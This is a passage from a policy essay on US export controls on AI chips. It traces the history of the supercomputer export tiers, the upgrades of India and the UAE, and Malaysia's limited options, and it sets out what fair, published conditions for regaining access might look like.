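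China may have doubted that it would win. It would also have gained little by winning, because the Appellate Body can no longer hear new appeals. The United States has blocked appointments to the body for years, partly because it thinks the judges exceeded their powers, and since December 2019 the body has had fewer than the three members it needs to hear a case.

The WTO doesn't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an unadopted report isn't binding. A government that loses before a panel can therefore block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which currently can't hear appeals. The United States did this in January 2023 with the steel and Hong Kong reports, and would presumably do the same if Malaysia won.

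Without an adopted report, Malaysia couldn't get the WTO's permission to retaliate with tariffs. Dozens of members, including Singapore and Brazil, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States hasn't joined them. The Johor company couldn't bring a case itself, because only governments can use the WTO's dispute system.

Malaysia could still benefit from the first stage. The United States would be expected to reply to a request for consultations within 10 days and begin talks within 30. BIS's procedures give a listed government no such timetable. Malaysian officials could use the talks to ask which companies Washington suspects and what risk it would accept, though nobody could force the Americans to answer. To get these talks, Malaysia would have to start a legal dispute with a government that has threatened import restrictions, while Anwar is still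 trying to negotiate with it.

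## Whether a country can earn better access

No court or trade panel is likely to take Malaysia off the five-country list, so its best hope is to convince the US government that chips are safe there. The United States may have good reasons to tell Malaysia how to do that, whether or not it owes Malaysia anything.

### Why known conditions might help the United States

The United States needs other governments to inspect data centres, prosecute smugglers and track who holds the chips. This costs those governments money and some business with China, so they will probably do more of it if they expect something in return.

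Suppose, to invent some figures, that tighter controls would cost Malaysia $500 million and that getting off the list would be worth $2 billion. The effort then pays only if it has at least a one in four chance of working:

$500 million ÷ $2 billion = 25%

If Malaysia's ministers don't know what BIS wants, they might put the chance of earning better access at 10% and do as little as possible. If BIS published its conditions and had a record of sticking to them, the ministers might put it at 80%. BIS listed Malaysia even though the country had introduced export permits in 2025, which won't have raised anyone's estimate.

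Winter-Levy and a co-author made a similar case in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published five days before BIS announced that it would drop the rule. They wanted Trump to keep country tiers but revise them. The top group would include the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland, and Washington would say openly that other countries could join it. They thought this would give the United States more leverage and make the policy look less like a permanent exclusion of the Global South. But they also wanted to cut the middle group's licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year per company to about 300.

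CSIS gave a more cynical reason for offering countries a path to better access. It compared the American system to an empire whose benefits "must always seem within reach", even to those who will never get them, and warned that countries otherwise become resentful and stop cooperating. A path that no country could complete would also prevent this, but only until governments noticed that it was impossible.

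The Carnegie article also predicted that if Washington restricted one group of countries at a time, smuggling would move elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, and force further rounds of controls. Eighteen months later, BIS restricted Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia, though it has published no evidence of smuggling in Brazil.

### Why officials might keep the conditions vague

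A government that publishes its conditions for better access can't easily ask for more. Malaysia might be willing to turn away some Chinese investors to get off the list, but if BIS asked only for better inspections, Malaysia would offer nothing more.

Winter-Levy and his co-author accepted part of this argument. They thought Washington should keep some bargaining power by saying that an upgrade was possible without specifying exactly which reforms would earn it. They suggested pressing the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, and pressing India to lower trade barriers and buy American oil and gas instead of Russian.

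They were much more doubtful about relying on deals alone. The Commerce and State departments have limited staff, and dozens of negotiations at once could leave thousands of licence applications stuck. Officials in a hurry might also grant access for too little in return, such as larger purchases of American soybeans.

Their compromise seems to suit governments with experienced diplomats and something to offer, but it is less useful for stopping diversion. The United States needs much the same things from Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so it could write the conditions once, and each government could do most of the work of meeting them before involving American officials. If Washington might also ask for soybean purchases, a government can't tell whether better customs checks will be enough, and it will again lower its estimate of the chance of success.

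### Four tiers for supercomputers

The United States had sorted countries into tiers before. In January 1996 it introduced four tiers for exports of high-performance computers, meaning supercomputers and the larger servers of the time. It measured the computers' speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

| Tier | Some of the countries | When an export needed a licence in 1996 |
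|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico | Never |
| 2 | Brazil, Poland, South Africa, Southeast Asian countries | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel, Pakistan | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, or 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Almost always, with a presumption of denial |

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for members of Congress, says officials placed each country by considering whether it followed international agreements against the spread of weapons, how good its relations with the United States were, and whether computers might be diverted from it. These criteria are clearer than those BIS gave for its partner list in 2025, but officials still had to judge how much weight to give each.

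India and Israel were in tier 3 with China and Russia. India and Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is a reason specific to them. But McLoughlin and Fergusson wrote that some countries were in tier 3 because of their region, regardless of their own conduct. A government can't remove that reason by signing a treaty or hiring inspectors, because it can't change its location.

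In July 1999, President Clinton moved Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Brazil from tier 2 to tier 1, after they had waited three and a half years. He attributed the whole package of changes to rapid progress in the computer industry, according to *Export Controls* (1999), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examines the government's work for Congress. That progress could justify raising the computing performance limit for every country, but it can't explain why Brazil moved up and South Africa didn't. Alliances and arms control may both have counted, since the three European countries had joined NATO that March and Brazil had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before.

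In January 2001 Clinton merged tiers 1 and 2, on the grounds that tier 2 countries posed no proliferation or security threat. Most of them, including Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia, therefore reached the top tier after five years without having to do anything in particular. Brazil was already there, so all five of the countries that BIS listed in November 2026 had once been in the top tier for computers.

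### What Congress and the auditors did

Congress made it harder for countries to leave tier 3. A November 1997 law required the president to give Congress 120 days' notice before removing a country from the tier, and barred him from removing some countries at all. Congress later cut the notice period to 60 days. The president also had to justify any increase in the computer speed above which exporters to tier 3 had to notify the government, then wait six months before the change took effect. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's controls on computer exports.

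Congress had some reason to worry. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the controls, and a Chinese military institute had obtained a Sun Microsystems computer. But the law applied to the whole tier, so an Israeli university faced extra checks partly because of what Russian and Chinese buyers had done.

The checks were fairly quick, though. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3, and other departments had ten days to object. A department that objected was supposed to say whether it feared the computer would be diverted to a military buyer or to one involved in weapons proliferation. If none objected, the sale to a civilian buyer could go ahead unless the computer was fast enough to need a licence. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 high-performance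 computers for tier 3, of which 1,924 went to China. Only 141 of the approved computers had needed a licence.

India and Israel also gained access as the speed limit rose, although they stayed in the same tier.

| Year | Speed above which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

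The limit rose 27-fold in six years. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit an ordinary PC for an Indian office could have needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) exempted computers up to 190,000 MTOPS from licensing for nearly every destination. But according to GAO, exports of the fastest machines to India and Israel still needed licences in 2006, ten years after the tiers began.

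GAO repeatedly found the official reasons for these increases inadequate. In 1999 it complained that Clinton's report to Congress did not define its key terms, so nobody could assess the new limits for tier 3. The law required an assessment of how foreign military uses would affect national security, but the White House had instead discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry. The White House had also exaggerated the foreign competition. In 2001 GAO told Congress that the latest changes were "not adequately justified", and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of the next increase.

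The auditors were worried that officials were loosening controls too easily, and it wasn't their job to ask whether Israel had waited too long. Still, their findings suggest that the market did more for tier 3 buyers than the buyers' governments did. American companies wanted to sell, and customers could link ordinary machines to get the speed they needed, so the controls were becoming pointless. That is less likely to happen with AI chips, which come from very few suppliers. The diffusion rule's national cap also stayed fixed while chips improved.

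### India's thirteen-year climb

India's status began to improve in August 2005, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed some Indian organisations from its trade blacklist and dropped certain licence requirements that the United States had imposed without its partners (*Removal of License Requirements for Exports and Reexports to India*, 2005). BIS lifted more restrictions in January 2015. In January 2017, after the two countries had declared themselves Major Defense Partners, it adopted a general policy of approving many exports to India (BIS, 2017).

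On 3 August 2018 India became the 37th country in group A:5. Exporters who meet certain conditions can ship many sensitive military and industrial goods to this group without applying for a licence each time.

In return, India joined three of the four international groups through which states coordinate export controls: the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, in 2018. Membership involves obligations. Wassenaar members, for example, report sensitive transfers twice a year and tell each other when they refuse certain licences.

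The United States upgraded India even though India had not joined the fourth group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. BIS's August 2018 rule cites the defence partnership as well as the memberships, and describes the United States as a reliable supplier for India's military modernisation. BIS also acknowledged that India had joined the other three groups with "the effective support of the United States". The criteria were public, but Washington helped India to meet them and overlooked the one it missed. A country that mattered less to Washington could hardly count on the same treatment.

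The upgrade didn't protect India for long. In January 2025 BIS drew up a new list of partners for the diffusion rule and left India off it. Thirteen years of work on export controls had earned India a place in the top group for other purposes, but BIS didn't use that group to decide who could buy AI chips freely.

### The Emirati procedure

The United Arab Emirates rose much faster than India. On 10 July 2026, BIS moved it from D:4 to A:5 under the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). India had joined three of the four export control groups, but the regulations' table of countries lists the UAE in none of them.

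BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, but exempted the buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740:

- government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries

Any other company in the UAE can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days. BIS must then tell the company within five days, so it should have an answer within 35 days. A company in Johor may wait 90 days or more for a licence that covers only one transaction.

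In other ways the procedure is not very generous. The supplement doesn't require BIS to give reasons for a refusal, and it sets no penalty if the Secretary misses the deadline. BIS decides case by case, considering American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance. Respect for human rights is not among the listed criteria, although the diffusion rule would have required it of approved companies.

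The approvals for G42 and Core42 will also expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply like anyone else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) was in force with these terms in late August. It probably stayed in force after the November 2026 rule. Neither BIS's summary of that rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions the UAE, and the supplement was never part of the diffusion rule, which BIS was rescinding. But BIS also amended the section of the regulations on which the Emirati exemption depends, so this isn't certain.

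### Why the UAE has deadlines and Malaysia doesn't

BIS gave several reasons for upgrading the UAE. The UAE had worked with the United States against Iran for decades and had recently played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It had invested over $1 trillion in the United States. It also had a good system of trade controls, and a BIS officer there works with the local authorities. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) added that the change would create revenue for American technology companies.

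Only the trade controls have much to do with whether chips reach China. BIS also praised the UAE as a "critical global commercial and logistics hub". It admitted that smugglers could exploit the UAE's transport links, but trusted its cooperation with the authorities there to prevent this. Singapore is also such a hub, and its government has invited American checks, yet BIS listed it as a diversion risk four months later.

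The deadlines probably exist because the UAE had a deal with Washington and could ask for terms. BIS described the UAE's chip access as consistent with the May 2025 agreement. Workload is a less likely explanation. BIS expected the upgrade to save only about 50 licence applications a year, so it may not expect many requests to join the list, while Malaysia, with its many data-centre projects, would probably generate more work. But BIS already has deadlines for ordinary licences everywhere, and a deadline only requires officials to decide, not to approve.

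Other countries couldn't expect to get the same upgrade as the UAE through a general system. On 14 July 2026, four days after the UAE's upgrade took effect, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

The differences are sometimes hard to defend. The Emirati armed forces can receive H100s without a licence, while a university in Bangkok needs one. The Commerce Secretary has to consult more colleagues to approve one Emirati company than to add a whole country to the November 2026 list.

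### What moved countries up

| Country and year | Time taken | What seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, Hungary, Czech Republic and Brazil, 1999 | 3½ years in tier 2 | Perhaps NATO membership and arms control |
| Rest of tier 2, 2001 | 5 years in tier 2 | Faster computers everywhere, and little perceived threat |
| India, 2018 | 13 years from the first concessions | Export control memberships and the defence partnership |
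| UAE, 2026 | 14 months from its technology deal | Help against Iran, investment and trade controls |

There are too few cases to show how much each factor counts, especially since officials had an interest in describing their reasons favourably. But meeting criteria seems to have helped most when the United States also wanted the country as a partner. India's memberships gave officials a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do. The UAE got into the same group without any of those memberships, though only its approved buyers get the full benefits.

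Investment clearly mattered for the UAE, but there is no sign that it did for Poland in 1999. The evidence that lobbying by governments works is weaker still. The computer industry lobbied for higher speed limits and got them, which helped India and Israel as a side effect. Switzerland hired lobbyists in 2025, but it regained its access when BIS dropped the diffusion rule for everyone.

Given this record, a government might sensibly tighten its controls and also look for something else the United States wants. That is discouraging for Malawi, which has little to offer.

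### When the conditions themselves are unfair

A country could face published conditions, applied honestly, and still have a fair complaint about what they are.

Some conditions are plainly related to the risk. If BIS asks Malaysia to inspect its data centres, for example, the inspections would reduce diversion. Asking a company to remove Chinese networking equipment is a little less clearly related. It may protect the chips, but CSIS thought the diffusion rule was also meant to make countries choose sides between Washington and Beijing. Malaysia's elected government has chosen not to take sides, and many Malaysians presumably agree.

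Other conditions have nothing to do with diversion. The UAE helped the United States against Iran, and another government might refuse because it thought the strikes were wrong. If its hospitals and universities lost computing power as a result, Washington would be using chips to influence a decision about war.

A defender can answer that states have always rewarded their friends. The United States may give the UAE something extra without wronging Thailand, just as someone may lend a car to one neighbour and not another. I think this is persuasive when the benefit really is extra, which depends on what access the country had before. The UAE needed licences and gained an exemption for some buyers. Malaysian companies, however, could buy chips freely until November 2026. If Washington asked Malaysia for investment in exchange for restoring the access it had just taken away, that would look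 more like a threat than an offer.

BIS's stated reason for the list, diversion risk, also limits what it can ask of a country before removing it. If Malaysia reduced its diversion risk to a normal level and BIS still wanted money or diplomatic support, the stated reason would no longer justify the restriction. BIS would have to admit to another reason or take Malaysia off the list.

Under its terms, G42 can lose its approval unless it becomes American or applies again. American-owned companies in the five listed countries are already exempt, so becoming American may be the surest way for a company to get better access. A country can hardly do the same, and it would lose some control over its best AI companies if they all became American.

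### What a fair path would specify

BIS could write conditions that avoid most of these problems. For Malaysia, they might look like this:

- Malaysia inspects every large data centre once a year, and BIS officials may come along.
- Inspectors find at least 98% of the servers they look for.
- Each government answers the other's questions about suspected smugglers within 30 days.
- After two good years, BIS decides within 60 days whether to remove Malaysia from the list, and if it refuses, it names the condition that Malaysia failed.
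- BIS can put Malaysia back on the list only for a failure it identifies, except in an emergency.

The exact numbers matter less than Malaysia's ability to check its own progress. The third condition binds both sides because Singapore has complained of getting little help from American investigators. None of the conditions depends on Malaysia's location, its investments abroad or its position on Iran. Meeting them also costs less for countries with fewer data centres, so a poor country wouldn't need Malaysia's budget to qualify.

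BIS would give up some bargaining power, and a later administration could still write a new list, as happened to India. A signed agreement would make that more awkward but wouldn't prevent it.

Singapore is a harder case, because chips might still leak through its busy port even if it met every condition. BIS could then reasonably keep the country on the list but offer Singaporean companies the procedure it already offers Emirati ones, and also give reasons for its decisions. A bank or university there could apply, get an answer in 35 days, and buy chips based on its own record.
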